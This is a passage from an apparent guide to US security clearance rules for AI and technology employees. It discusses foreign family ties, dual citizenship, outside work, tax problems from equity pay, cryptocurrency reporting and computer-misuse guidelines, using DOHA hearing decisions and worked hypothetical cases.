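For an applicant with parents in China or Russia, the very heavy burden works much like a blacklist with exceptions. Walsh and colleagues are formally correct in telling applicants that there is no country blacklist, and some people do meet the burden. Hale (2023), in *ISCR Case No. 22-00259*, cleared an applicant with relatives in Iran.

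A place can also become riskier over time. The Appeal Board has ruled that judges must assess Hong Kong on its present circumstances, not its past as a British colony. Benson (2024) cleared an applicant with a sibling and an uncle in Taiwan (*ISCR Case No. 23-01677*), but in February 2026 the Board reversed a clearance in another Taiwan case, in which the applicant had regular contact with parents.

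Ties to allied countries can also raise security concerns. A June 2026 case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals concerned Israel, which the United States has formally designated a major ally. The record included an argument that a "current coincidental interest" between the two countries did not reduce the risk. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, Hale (2026) observed that friendly nations have also spied on the United States, especially in economic, scientific and technical fields. The government still has to produce evidence about the country, however. It offered none about Spain, where the applicant was born, and Hale found no heightened risk there.

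### A scientist with parents in China and a manager with parents in India

Two decisions from 2026 show the importance of the country most clearly because the applicants were so alike. Both were 44, had come to the United States as graduate students and worked for government contractors. They became citizens in 2022 and 2024. Both had retired parents abroad and colleagues who praised them.

Harvey's applicant was a materials scientist with an American doctorate in mechanical engineering. His wife and three daughters were US citizens, he owned a home in the United States, and he had no property or bank account in China. His mother had been a front desk clerk at a local hospital. His father, a former clerk in a government agency, had retired after a disability in 2007 and was in poor health following a stroke. The scientist texted or phoned them once or twice a week about health, food and family,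 and had travelled to China with his family four times since 2018.

Harvey refused the clearance in July 2026, finding the man's ties to the United States strong but insufficient. The judge said the Chinese government could, for example, stop any pension or other benefits it gave the parents to put pressure on their son. The parents' obscurity did not help his case, because the Appeal Board has held that a relative's obscurity is not a meaningful measure of risk. Harvey also stressed that the decision was not a judgement on the man's loyalty.

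The government had also cited the scientist's parents-in-law, but they had moved to the United States in 2024 and 2025 and become permanent residents. Harvey decided those two allegations in the scientist's favour with little discussion. Moving relatives to the United States is probably the most effective mitigation, but few applicants can arrange it, and it is even harder for a parent who has had a stroke.

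Hyams (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00268*, granted a clearance to the manager with parents in India. On paper this applicant had more foreign ties. His parents, parents-in-law and an estranged brother lived in India, and he and his wife owned five properties there worth about $375,000. In its notice on India, the government mentioned cyber espionage, industrial espionage prosecutions and terrorism.

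The manager's lawyer responded with his own notice, drawn from US government documents that described India as a close strategic partner and a major defence partner. He included a map showing that the parents lived some 2,500 miles from the regions with serious terrorism warnings. The manager owned ten rental properties in the United States, worth about $4.25 million, and was trying to sell his properties in India. Hyams found that four mitigating conditions applied, including casual and infrequent contact, and called the character evidence "particularly compelling".

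The difference in outcome seems to be mainly due to the foreign country involved. The manager's American wealth helped him answer the concern about foreign property, but the scientist faced no such concern. The judges may also have differed in strictness. Hyams accepted that contact with parents could be casual, and Harvey probably would not have. Still, no lawyer could have found official American documents describing China as a close partner, and without them the scientist had little evidence to counter the government's notice.

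### Partners, in-laws and housemates

Guideline B can also affect applicants whose own relatives are all American. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026) is an Appeal Board ruling on a man in his mid-forties who spoke no Chinese. He had met his wife, who came from China, on a dating site in 2010. She became a US citizen in 2022, and they had a disabled child and about $400,000 in US assets. A judge had cleared him in December 2025, finding that his wife had "minimal contact" with her family.

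The government appealed, and the Appeal Board reversed the decision two months later. The wife had video-called her parents every week or two until her husband's case began, then cut back to about once a month because she feared he would lose his job. The Board gave the reduction little weight because the relationship itself had not changed. It added that she and two of her cousins "were raised as sisters" and that she still spoke to one of them every week. The husband's inability to talk to his in-laws did not matter either, because the Board presumed he shared his wife's affection for them.

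A Russian-born engineer made a similar attempt, reducing contact with his relatives after August 2025 to ease the government's concern (Harvey 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-00963*). He still lost, and the Appeal Board upheld the refusal in June 2026. Judges give more weight to how people behaved before the process began, so an applicant who stops calling home gains very little, upsets the family, and may even confirm that the relationship matters.

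The condition on shared living quarters covers housemates and unmarried partners. The Board words its presumption of affection for in-laws in terms of a spouse's family, so it may not extend to a partner's parents, which might help an unmarried applicant a little. The adjudicator can still ask whether a housemate or partner brings a heightened risk. A housemate from Toronto would be much less of a problem than one whose father works for a ministry in Beijing.

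### Friends and business associates

Adjudicators do not automatically presume affection for friends and colleagues, so an applicant has more room to argue that the contact is casual. In *ISCR Case No. 08-06473*, Goldstein (2011) cleared a man with business contacts, a long-time friend and a small bank account in China, citing the man's longstanding relationships in the United States. Goldstein has since joined the Appeal Board and signed the 2026 ruling against the husband with Chinese in-laws. The difference between friends and family may explain why the outcomes differed, although relations with China have also worsened a great deal since 2011.

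Hale's applicant, a Spanish-born professor of semiconductor electronics at a leading American university, is the most useful recent example for technology staff. He had founded two American companies with former doctoral students from China, advised two Spanish companies, and sat on the boards of research bodies linked to the Spanish government. The government raised concerns under Guidelines B, C and L.

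Hale cleared the professor in June 2026. By then one former student had left the first company, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second from 30 percent to 5 percent. Both companies were American and had other shareholders. The professor had told his university about his outside work and listed his associations on the clearance form. Hale contrasted him with applicants who have family in a high-risk country, where the government could apply pressure directly.

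The professor also resigned from two Spanish advisory boards on 1 April 2026, nearly two weeks after his hearing and a day before the record closed. Hale accepted this as mitigation, although the Appeal Board had given the wife's reduced phone calls almost no credit. The two results are easier to reconcile under Guideline L, where ODNI expressly lists stopping an activity as mitigation. Hale's reasoning looks generous under Guideline B. He wrote that the professor had cut off all contact with his former students, but the professor had eaten lunch with one of them in December and still had a small stake in that student's company.

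### Dual citizenship and Guideline C

ODNI does not treat holding a second nationality, using its rights or acquiring it as disqualifying unless there is an objective conflict with US interests or an attempt to conceal it. Before 2017, some departments made people give up foreign citizenship or foreign passports, according to Walsh and colleagues. Individual agencies may still set stricter standards than ODNI's.

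The disqualifying conditions are actions, including working for a foreign government or army, hiding a foreign passport from security officials, entering or leaving the United States on a foreign passport, and declaring an intention to renounce US citizenship. Applying for another citizenship is also listed, which seems to conflict with ODNI's statement that acquiring one is not disqualifying by itself. In practice, the timing and the reason matter. Tully Legal's *Security Clearance Issues for Dual Citizens* calls applying after becoming a US citizen a red flag, and warns that many adjudicators see travel on a foreign passport as a sign of foreign preference.

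An engineer with Irish citizenship through a parent has an easy case, because ODNI lists citizenship based solely on parentage or birth as mitigating. Other mitigating facts include a willingness to renounce the foreign citizenship and having used the rights of that citizenship before becoming a US citizen. An engineer who gets a second passport to avoid American law has a difficult case.

*Pick a Side*, a report from the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for lower immigration, proposes a much stricter rule that would bar dual citizens from classified information. Its author, Nick Pietrowicz, is a State Department attorney. In its July 2025 announcement, the center said that the current process does not address the risk consistently (Center for Immigration Studies, 2025).

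A clear ban on dual citizens would be easy to apply, but it would miss many of the people whom judges consider the greatest risk. China and India do not allow dual nationality, so neither the materials scientist nor the manager was a dual citizen. The ban would have covered the Russian engineer, who was denied clearance under Guideline B anyway. It would also have covered a 29-year-old contractor employee, born in the United States, who was a Libyan citizen through his parents but had never held a Libyan passport. Hogan (2026) cleared him in *ISCR Case No. 23-02606*.

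### Outside work and Guideline L

One disqualifying condition under Guideline L covers any service, paid or unpaid, for a foreign government, national or organisation. Reviewing papers for a foreign journal or helping to run a software project based in Berlin could meet it. Service with an American organisation, like the weekend think tank work described earlier, can also count if the organisation publishes on "protected technology", a term SEAD 4 does not define. Most published AI research presumably falls outside that term, but writing about export-controlled chip designs or a model's military uses might not.

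Because the conditions are so broad, the outcome depends mostly on how the security office views the activity. A researcher who asks before joining a foreign advisory board has a good answer whatever the office decides. Someone who accepts first and mentions it later may also face a concern about failure to report. Resolving an outside activities concern (Guideline L) does not resolve a foreign influence concern (Guideline B). In *ISCR Case No. 24-01091*, Harvey (2025) found that the applicant had resolved the first but refused the clearance over the second.

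### What an AI researcher has to list and report

Suppose a US citizen who trains language models moves to a classified contract. The researcher has foreign co-authors, works with strangers on open-source code, gives talks abroad, once interned at a foreign laboratory and lives with a partner who is in the US on a work visa. Most of these ties are routine, but the researcher must decide which to declare.

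The form requires applicants to list foreign nationals with whom they have close or continuing contact and to whom they, their spouse or their partner are bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. Walsh and colleagues explain that naturalised Americans and dual US citizens do not count as foreign nationals here, so a colleague who became a US citizen last year does not belong in this part of the form. The researcher should be able to sort most professional contacts with these criteria.

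A co-author in Zurich with whom the researcher writes a paper every year probably belongs on the list of foreign contacts, since "common interests" is a broad phrase, but a co-author on a large paper whom the researcher has never spoken to probably does not. The Zurich co-author is unlikely to create a heightened risk. A regular co-author at a Chinese state laboratory might, and the researcher would need to show that the contact was limited to published work and was not a close friendship.

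A researcher who does open-source work may know a regular collaborator only by a username. Walsh and colleagues advise applicants to give the details they have, explain the relationship in the comments, and in most cases not contact the person for the missing ones. Exchanging occasional code reviews with a stranger looks like casual contact unless the stranger begins to ask about the employer's unreleased models or offers paid consulting. ODNI lists signs that foreign nationals are trying to make a person more vulnerable as a separate concern, so the researcher should report such questions or offers even if nothing came of them.

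Giving talks abroad usually does not hurt a clearance application. The Spanish-born professor had attended two or three scientific conferences in China, most recently in 2019, and Hale did not count them against him. A researcher who speaks abroad should keep the invitation and a record of who paid, because a fee from a foreign government would come under Guideline L.

The effect of the internship depends mostly on which laboratory hosted it. A summer at a private company in London or Paris would seldom delay a clearance. If the laboratory belonged to a foreign government, Guideline C could apply, though the concern would be smaller if the country were low-risk and time had passed. An internship at a Chinese AI company would be considerably harder to explain, because the government's standard notice on China describes a state that directs private firms in its pursuit of technology.

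The partner is potentially the most serious issue. If the partner is French, with parents retired in Lyon, the case is probably straightforward. If the partner is Chinese and calls home every week, the researcher may be in a worse position than the husband who lost on appeal, because his wife was a US citizen with a child in the country. A partner on a temporary visa has less settled ties to the United States and may have to leave. The researcher can do little except disclose the relationship fully, document the couple's life in the United States and get advice before accepting a job that depends on the clearance.

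Once the researcher has a clearance, Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), the ODNI directive on what clearance holders must report, also applies. The main foreign items are personal travel abroad, which normally needs advance approval, and continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy. Clearance holders must also report any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence officer, however brief. They normally don't have to report a friendly conversation after a conference talk, but they would have to report a close, continuing relationship with someone they met there. Agencies and employers may add their own rules, so the company's security office is the best place to check a doubtful case.

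Reporting also protects the clearance holder later. The contractor employee with Libyan parents told his employer and received approval before he went to Libya in July 2024 to support them after an aunt's death. The United States had suspended operations at its embassy there and was advising against all travel. The employee kept his clearance. Hogan also considered an automated alert that linked an unnamed relative to another government database, but gave it little weight because it did not identify the relative or the concern. Someone who made the same trip without telling anyone would have faced a further charge under Guideline B.

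### Whether the guideline is fair to naturalised citizens

Guideline B weighs more on Americans who immigrated as adults, who usually have parents abroad, than on those whose families have lived in the country for generations. Judges impose the heaviest burden when the relatives are in China, so the guideline probably falls especially hard on Chinese Americans with close family there. In the materials scientist's case, his devotion to his parents counted against him.

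The government responds that it judges people's circumstances, not their origins. ODNI forbids discrimination by race or national origin, and a 1960 executive order states that refusing a clearance is in no sense a finding about a person's loyalty. The cases give this some support. The husband who spoke no Chinese lost his case because of his wife's family, while a Chinese American whose relatives all live in the United States should have no foreign family ties for the adjudicator to weigh.

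This is a reasonable defence of the rule's wording, but it is less convincing about the rule's effects, since a rule about where parents live will burden immigrants in nearly every case, however fairly each judge applies it. The refused scientist may also take little comfort that nobody doubts his loyalty. The defence is strongest where an applicant would work on secrets that China is known to want, and weaker for jobs where limiting access could contain the risk. ODNI allows clearances with conditions, but Harvey did not discuss one for the scientist.

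The size of the difference is hard to measure because the government does not collect demographic data on clearance applicants. Published DOHA decisions cannot substitute for this data because they cover only contested cases. ClearanceJobs reported in 2023 that a RAND study of bias in vetting recommended letting applicants volunteer demographic information. According to ClearanceJobs, RAND specifically criticized the questions on crime and money, but not those on foreign ties.

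The clearance form already requires applicants to give their place of birth and say how they became citizens. ODNI could therefore compare refusals under Guideline B for naturalised and US-born applicants, and for people born in different countries, without adding questions or relying on volunteers. The comparison would not show whether any particular refusal was wrong, but it would show how much of the burden falls on immigrants.

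## Debt, tax, sudden wealth and cryptocurrency

Adjudicators assess an applicant's finances mainly under Guideline F, on financial considerations, and financial problems are among the most common reasons for denying a clearance. The guideline covers people who cannot or will not pay their debts, people who break tax law, and people who have more money than their known income explains. An employee of an AI company can come close to all three situations within a year because much of the pay comes in shares. A researcher may be worth millions on paper in January, owe more tax in April than they have in the bank, and hold a lot of cash by October.

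Applicants have far more control over this than over where their parents live, and good records settle many of the questions.

### Why debt, tax and wealth are separate concerns

ODNI worries that someone who does not pay debts may lack self-control or judgement, and that a person who is badly overstretched financially has more reason to do something illegal for money. It is also concerned about people who skip tax returns, because they have ignored a legal duty whether or not they could afford the tax. Wealth that a person's known income cannot explain might come from crime, and ODNI specifically mentions espionage.

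Resolving one of these concerns does not resolve the others. For example, a wealthy applicant who pays every bill early still has to explain a missing tax return.

Applicants with debts usually argue that the cause was largely beyond their control, such as a lost job, a business downturn, a divorce or a medical emergency. This condition also requires that they acted responsibly afterwards, so someone who lost a job and never called the bank does not meet it. ODNI also accepts a good-faith effort to repay, credit counselling that is clearly working, and a documented dispute over whether the debt is valid. Old and isolated problems count for less.

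Walsh and colleagues tell applicants that mortgages and student loans are not generally a risk if the borrower pays them as agreed, and that a single overdue account is unlikely to disqualify them on its own. Repeatedly ignoring creditors is much worse, especially if the borrowed money went on gambling or reckless spending.

ODNI's guidelines treat a tax problem as mitigated when the person has arranged with the tax authority to file or pay and is keeping to the arrangement. A promise to make an arrangement does not meet this condition.

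An applicant can resolve a concern about affluence by showing that the money came from a legal source. A payslip, brokerage statement or will should be enough. ODNI sets no limit on wealth and does not consider whether the person deserved it.

The financial section of the clearance form mostly covers debt and tax. In OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), the current edition of the SF-86, applicants report bankruptcy, unfiled or unpaid taxes, defaults, liens and debts more than 120 days late. Nearly all of these questions cover only the previous seven years, but applicants must report gambling problems from any time. The section has no question about how much money the applicant has, so an adjudicator would normally learn of unexplained wealth some other way, such as an interview, a colleague's report or the automated checks of continuous vetting.

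### How judges treat late taxes

Tax is probably the part of Guideline F that well-paid applicants most often underestimate. Many people treat a late return as an administrative matter that they can settle with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by paying a penalty. The clearance guide *Unfiled Taxes and Your Clearance* describes the government's interest as "Judgment, not revenue", which explains why paying late does not always help.

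Borgstrom (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00273*, denied a clearance to an applicant who had filed and paid federal and state taxes late. Murphy (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-01144*, denied one to an applicant who had not filed US returns for several years while living overseas, and whose documents did not show that the returns had since been filed. The second case should worry anyone who has spent a few years at a laboratory in London or Zurich. The United States expects its citizens to file wherever they live, even if they owe nothing, and people can easily forget this while paying another country's taxes.

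Applicants who filed their taxes late sometimes receive a clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 18-00620*, Hess (2018) cleared a man who had failed to file his federal returns on time for six years, from 2007 to 2012. He had misunderstood his filing obligations and had filed all the returns by the time of the decision. The cause of the lapse and the completed filings evidently mattered more than the number of late returns.

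A married couple's cases show that clearance decisions are hard to predict. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00626*, decided in April 2026, Dorsey (2026) found that the wife had mitigated the financial concerns and granted her a clearance. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00742*, decided in May, Harvey (2026) refused her husband a clearance over delinquent federal income tax, although the couple filed jointly. The two judges may have seen different evidence, or one spouse may have been more responsible for the problem. Walsh and colleagues warn that a person may have to answer for financial obligations shared with a partner, but each case depends on what that applicant did. An engineer whose spouse handles the taxes should probably check the returns before signing the clearance form.

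### Tax bills on shares that nobody can sell

Private technology companies pay staff partly in stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units (promises of shares). Both can produce a tax bill much larger than the cash the employee has.

Suppose an employee has incentive stock options, which receive favourable tax treatment, to buy 20,000 shares at $5 each. The company now values the shares at $105. The employee pays $100,000 to exercise the options and has a paper gain of $2 million. The employee does not yet owe ordinary income tax on the gain, but the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation with a top rate of 28 percent, may come to roughly half a million dollars. The shares have no public market, so the employee cannot sell some to pay the tax.

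Restricted stock units cause a milder version of the same problem. Many private companies delay the tax until the shares can be sold, then withhold some of the shares for the IRS. The standard federal withholding rate on the first million dollars of such pay is 22 percent, but a highly paid engineer may owe 35 or 37 percent. On $800,000 of shares, the gap is about $110,000, due the following April. An employee who has already spent the money on a house deposit then has a tax debt.

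In either case, the employee should still file on time. ODNI's Guideline F lists failure to file and failure to pay as separate concerns, so filing on time removes one even if the employee cannot pay in full. The employee should then set up an installment plan with the IRS and keep up the payments.

It is less certain whether the employee could also argue that the trouble was beyond their control. A collapse in the share price looks like a business downturn, but the employee chose to exercise their options, and a judge might reasonably ask why they took on a half-million-dollar liability without the cash to meet it.

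### Loans against shares

Some employees borrow against their shares to pay the tax or buy a home. A loan in good standing raises no concern by itself, and a borrower who pays on time has nothing to enter in the financial section of the SF-86, which asks about problem debts. If the share price falls, an employee whose lender can claim only the shares loses little else, but one whose lender can also pursue them personally could lose the shares and still owe a large debt. Contractor employees with a clearance at any level must also report bankruptcy or any debt more than 120 days late.

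Employees should also find out who the lender is. An adjudicator would consider a loan from an American bank only under Guideline F. A loan from a foreign investor, or from a fund that one controls, could give someone abroad power over the borrower's finances, so an adjudicator could also consider it under Guideline B.

### A sudden rise in wealth

When a company lets staff sell shares to investors, or lists on a stock exchange, hundreds of employees may become rich in the same week. Each can address the concern about unexplained affluence with documents such as the grant letter, the record of the sale and the tax return reporting the gain.

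DCSA's *ISL 2021-02* (2021), a letter that tells contractors how to apply the reporting rules, requires Top Secret clearance holders to report any "unusual infusion of assets" of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance, winnings or similar gains. DCSA does not explain whether shares that vest every quarter are "unusual" for someone whose contract provides for them. A one-off sale worth several hundred thousand dollars is more clearly unusual, and the employee should report it. Secret clearance holders have no equivalent duty under the letter, though their agency or employer may impose one.

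The $10,000 threshold for reporting new money suits a workforce on ordinary salaries. At a leading AI company, a single vesting date can be worth many times that, so reports would be too common to help much in detecting espionage. An expensive purchase alone would be equally uninformative. The useful check there is whether an employee's spending exceeds what their salary and shares could have produced, which requires knowing how much the shares produced.

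### Foreign buyers and foreign start-ups

Share sales and investments can raise concerns under Guideline B. One of its disqualifying conditions covers "substantial business, financial, or property interests in a foreign country", or in a business that foreigners own or operate, if the interest creates a heightened risk or a personal conflict of interest. ODNI excuses interests too small or routine to give anyone leverage, but sets no figure for "substantial". Judges seem to compare the foreign interest with what the person has in the United States, as with the manager whose American properties far outweighed those in India.

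Selling private stock to a foreign buyer is usually simple if the company organises the sale, because the employee receives the same price as everyone else, may never learn which investor bought the shares, and has no further dealings with them. A private deal needs more care. A foreign buyer who offers well above the going price, or who wants to talk about the company's unreleased models before signing, may be trying to make the seller vulnerable. Some deals also leave the seller with obligations to the foreign buyer for years, for example when the seller takes the money now and promises to hand over the shares when the company lists.

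Many private companies forbid staff to sell their shares without permission. Someone who sells secretly may have a problem under Guideline E, on personal conduct, which lists breaking a written commitment made as a condition of employment as a concern. The sale could damage a clearance application even though the income is in one sense legal.

An angel investment, a small personal stake in a young company, gives the investor a continuing financial interest. In the foreign section of the SF-86, applicants must state whether they, their spouse, live-in partner or dependent children have "EVER" had a foreign financial interest under their direct ownership or control, including property, bank accounts and shares in companies. The question excludes companies that trade on a US exchange, so applicants need not list shares in the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought on Nasdaq. They must list $25,000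 invested in a friend's Berlin start-up or shares kept from an earlier job at a private company in Paris.

An engineer is unlikely to lose a clearance over the Berlin stake, which would probably be a small part of their savings, in a friendly country, with little income attached. The same $25,000 in a Chinese company that designs AI chips would be a bigger problem, because it gives the engineer a financial reason to want that company to succeed in a field the government wants to protect. Incorporation in Delaware would not necessarily help, since the condition covers businesses that foreigners own or operate, wherever they are registered.

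What the investor does matters as well as what they own. An engineer who also advises the start-up, or sits on its board, may face Guideline L, on outside activities, and must answer the SF-86's questions about foreign business. Top Secret holders have to report direct involvement in a foreign business, foreign bank accounts and foreign property, down to a timeshare. (A direct stake in a cannabis company, foreign or American, brings its own difficulty under the drug rules.)

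### What the form asks about cryptocurrency

None of ODNI's thirteen guidelines mentions cryptocurrency. They took effect in June 2017 and the current SF-86 is from November 2016, before most technology workers had thought about the subject. Adjudicators therefore apply rules written for bank accounts and shares to coins and tokens.

The form's question on foreign financial interests does not name cryptocurrency. The law firm Steptoe concluded that the question "possibly" covers it, noting that one federal regulator treats it as currency, another as a commodity and the IRS as property. A sensible reading depends on where the coins are held. Tokens in an account at an exchange in Singapore closely resemble a foreign bank account or investment, and the applicant should list them. Bitcoin kept on a device at home in Oakland has no obvious country, so the case for listing it is weak. An applicant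 who is unsure risks very little by listing the holding and explaining it, and could lose a good deal by leaving it out.

The White House budget office approved the SF-86's replacement, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, in November 2023 (Federal News Network, *Goodbye SF-86?*, 2024). The new form cuts the look-back on financial questions from seven years to five, according to ClearanceJobs. Its question on foreign financial interests also covers five years instead of a lifetime. An applicant who closed an account at a foreign exchange seven years ago would have to consider it on the old form but not on the new one. The new form adds a question about foreign interests the applicant expects to own in future, but the listed examples still don't include cryptocurrency.

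### What clearance holders must report

Official advice on reporting cryptocurrency has changed several times. In 2018 a Pentagon office for contractor security said in an email that clearance holders should report bitcoin and similar currencies to a security officer. The Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, then said that this was not policy (Kyzer, 2021). A lawyer's column on ClearanceJobs (2018) advised clearance holders to avoid virtual currencies until the government issued guidance.

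The first cryptocurrency reporting rule came on 2 November 2020, in the Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020). It required the department's staff to report coins that a foreign state backs, hosts or manages, and wallets hosted by foreign exchanges. It applied to contractors only if their contract included it.

DCSA extended the rule to contractors in its letter of 12 August 2021. It covers people who hold a clearance at any level or are being processed for one. Employees tell their company's security office the name of the currency, the country that hosts the exchange and the dollar value. They need not report a holding if they don't know that a foreign state backs the coin or that a foreign exchange hosts the wallet, or if they have already declared it on the SF-86. They also need not report cryptocurrency held through a widely diversified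 fund, unless the fund consists entirely of coins backed, hosted or managed by a foreign state.

This letter is still the main public guidance for contractors, and it is more than five years old. DCSA's web page on the contractor security rules, *The NISPOM Rule*, refers companies to it.

The rule depends only on foreign involvement, not on the size of the holding. It requires an employee to report $50 of tokens on an exchange in the Seychelles but not $5 million of bitcoin on an American exchange. Wallets that people control themselves also appear to fall outside the rule. This makes some sense if the worry is that a foreign government could freeze an account or read its records, but it does little to identify an employee who is gambling their savings.

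The exemption for people who don't know where their exchange is based is also a weakness. Exchanges move between countries and often run separate American and international sites, so many customers are unsure where theirs is. Employees who check take on a duty to report that those who don't check avoid. Kyzer warns that a holding an employee can't verify, and so need not report, could still cause trouble later.

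The security office files a cryptocurrency holding as an "incident report", a category that DCSA also uses for arrests, foreign bank accounts and passports. Kyzer considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone would lose a clearance over cryptocurrency alone.

### How a holding turns into a security concern

The most common problem is probably tax. Because the IRS treats cryptocurrency as property, a person makes a taxable gain or loss when selling it, spending it or swapping one token for another. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Ahlgren* explains that the gain on bitcoin is the sale price minus what the owner paid, and that investors generally report it on Form 8949 and Schedule D. Many people know that selling for dollars counts but do not realise that swapping does too. Someone who made two hundred swaps in 2021 and reported none of them may have underpaid tax without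 receiving any dollars. An honest mistake followed by an amended return is a modest concern, but deliberate concealment, which ODNI calls fraudulent filing, is much more serious.

Prices can also fall before the tax is due. The clearest published decision on this is *ISCR Case No. 23-01211* (Borgstrom, 2024). The applicant had made more than $1 million from cryptocurrency in 2017 and owed about $296,954 in federal tax for that year, but his holdings had lost their value by February 2018, two months before the return was due. By January 2024 he owed $428,172 and had a plan to pay $500 a month. At that rate he would need 71 years to pay off the debt, even without interest.

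Borgstrom refused the clearance, finding that the man had not shown good-faith efforts to deal with his delinquent state taxes and had not overcome concerns about his mother and aunt, who were Iranian. The case shows how a paper fortune can leave a debt that lasts for years, though not that he was refused because of cryptocurrency. Anyone who receives shares in a volatile company runs the same risk. Setting aside money for the tax on the day of the gain would have avoided most of the debt.

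Losses can also raise a security concern. In one case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a 32-year-old employee of a defence contractor had put money into a well-known exchange that went bankrupt because of fraud. By the end of 2022 he had lost most of his life savings and could no longer pay his debts, all of which he listed on his clearance form. The fraud was plainly outside his control, so the open questions in a case like his are whether it was reasonable to keep most of his savings in one place and how he dealt with his creditors afterwards. He did not say how much he lost, and a figure backed by account records would have strengthened his explanation.

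Borrowing to invest is harder to excuse. In another case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the applicant bought $10,000 of gold on a credit card, sold it for $8,000, and stopped paying his cards in about 2023. He admitted that he had been living beyond his means. The analysis would be the same if he had bought tokens, though his loss might well have been larger. An adjudicator may also compare repeated borrowing for heavily leveraged bets to gambling, and ODNI specifically lists borrowing to fund gambling as a concern.

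Unexplained deposits from cryptocurrency sales raise the same concern as other unexplained wealth. If $90,000 arrives in an engineer's bank account from an exchange, the engineer needs to show where the coins came from. Exchange statements and a record of the bank transfer that paid for the coins are usually enough. Early adopters may struggle to show this, particularly if they mined coins on a university computer, bought them for cash from a stranger or used an exchange that has since disappeared. They should reconstruct what they can before the interview, using old emails and the public transaction records that most cryptocurrencies keep.

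Digital currencies backed by a foreign state are the simplest category because so few exist. China's digital yuan is the clearest example, and a clearance holder who opened a wallet for it on a trip to Shanghai should report it even if only a few dollars are left. No state backs Bitcoin, and a private company's dollar-linked token is not state-backed merely because the company is foreign.

The 2018 ClearanceJobs column predicted that an investigator who learned that someone held cryptocurrency would ask whether they had paid tax on the earnings and what they had spent the coins on. Someone who used bitcoin to buy drugs online has a problem under Guideline H and perhaps under Guideline J, on criminal conduct. Paying in bitcoin adds little to the problem, except that it leaves a permanent record of the transaction.

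In the SF-86, OPM promises not to use truthful answers about drugs, computer misuse or terrorist associations as evidence in a later criminal case, but it makes no such promise about the financial section. An applicant who has hidden large gains from the IRS should therefore see a tax lawyer before filling in the form, though leaving the answer out would create a worse problem under Guideline E.

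### An engineer with a share sale, a late return and tokens abroad

A hypothetical engineer at an AI company signs the SF-86 for a Secret clearance in November 2026. The engineer lives in Texas, which has no state income tax.

In October 2025 the engineer sold 4,000 shares in a company-organised sale at $260 each, for $1,040,000. The shares had cost $40,000, so the gain was $1 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent, the tax was $238,000. The engineer paid $200,000 of this in January 2026, then missed the April deadline without asking for an extension. The engineer filed the return on 15 September, five months late, and paid the remaining $38,000, about $9,500 in penalties and some interest.

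The engineer also has tokens on an exchange in the Seychelles, which cost $12,000 in 2021 and are now worth $30,000. While gathering records for the form, the engineer discovers that the 2024 tax return left out a $6,000 gain from a swap that year. The engineer files an amended return and pays the extra tax, about $1,130, in October 2026, before anyone has asked about it.

| Fact | Where it comes up | Records that help | What remains |
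|---|---|---|---|
| $1,040,000 from shares | Guideline F, unexplained affluence | Share grant, sale statement, tax return | Nothing |
| $30,000 of tokens abroad | Guideline B; SF-86 foreign interests; DCSA's reporting rule | Exchange statement, bank record of the $12,000 purchase | Almost nothing |
| 2025 return five months late | Guideline F; SF-86 tax question | IRS record of filing and payment | A question about judgement |
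| $6,000 gain missing from 2024 return | Guideline F; SF-86 tax question | Amended return, proof of payment | A small question about honesty |

The share sale is the largest sum in the table but the least troublesome, because it has a legal source and a complete paper trail. The tokens are harmless once the engineer has declared them. They amount to less than 4 percent of the $802,000 left from the sale after tax, so losing them would put little financial pressure on the engineer.

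However well the engineer documents the late return, the answer to the SF-86's tax question is still "Yes". An adjudicator would probably treat it as a single lapse, perhaps with a warning, because the earlier returns were on time, most of the money was paid before the deadline and the rest has been paid since. The missing $6,000 is a matter of good faith. The date on the amended return helps the engineer most, because a correction made in October looks conscientious, while one made the day after an investigator raised the subject would look like a reaction to being caught.

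Small changes would make the case much worse. If the engineer had put the whole $1,040,000 into tokens and lost it, the $238,000 tax bill would still be due, and the result would resemble the 2024 case. Three late returns in a row would suggest a habit. If the $30,000 of tokens had grown from a purchase the engineer could not document, the source of the money would become the main question, even though the amount is small. And if the engineer had already held a Top Secret clearance in October 2025, not reporting the share sale would have broken a rule, even though the money was legitimate.

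## Online behaviour, computer misuse and leaked company information

None of the thirteen guidelines is about online conduct as such, so adjudicators apply whichever ones cover the act. Two or three often apply to an engineer who once broke into a school network or kept a former employer's source code. Five guidelines cover most cases.

| Guideline | Conduct it covers | What can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
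| M, use of information technology | Entering, altering or using a system without authorisation; moving software or data on or off it against the rules | Time; minor misuse purely for an organisation's efficiency; an accident promptly corrected and reported; poor training |
| K, handling protected information | Disclosing, storing or copying government or company secrets against the rules | Time; a good response to retraining; unclear instructions; an isolated accident, promptly reported, with no sign of a leak |
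| E, personal conduct | Releasing proprietary information; breaking a written promise to an employer; conduct that invites blackmail | A minor or old offence; counselling; steps that remove the risk of blackmail |
| D, sexual behaviour | Criminal, compulsive, public or compromising behaviour, including by message or video | Behaviour that is private, consensual and discreet; treatment; time |
| A, allegiance to the United States | Advocating terrorism, sabotage or sedition; sympathy with people who use force or other illegal means against government | Ignorance of a group's unlawful aims, with a prompt break; brief curiosity or academic interest; time |

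ODNI defines information technology in Guideline M as any computer-based, mobile or wireless device that people use to create, store or move information. This includes both a teenager's laptop and a rented cluster of AI chips, so applicants gain little by pointing out that they owned the machine. Guideline K protects proprietary information as well as government secrets, so it covers an AI company's training code and unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

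### What investigators may look at

ODNI's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 5 (SEAD 5), sets the rules for reading applicants' posts. Agencies may collect public posts that bear on one of the guidelines. "Public" includes material available by subscription or purchase, so a paid newsletter would count, as presumably would an archive of old posts sold by a data broker.

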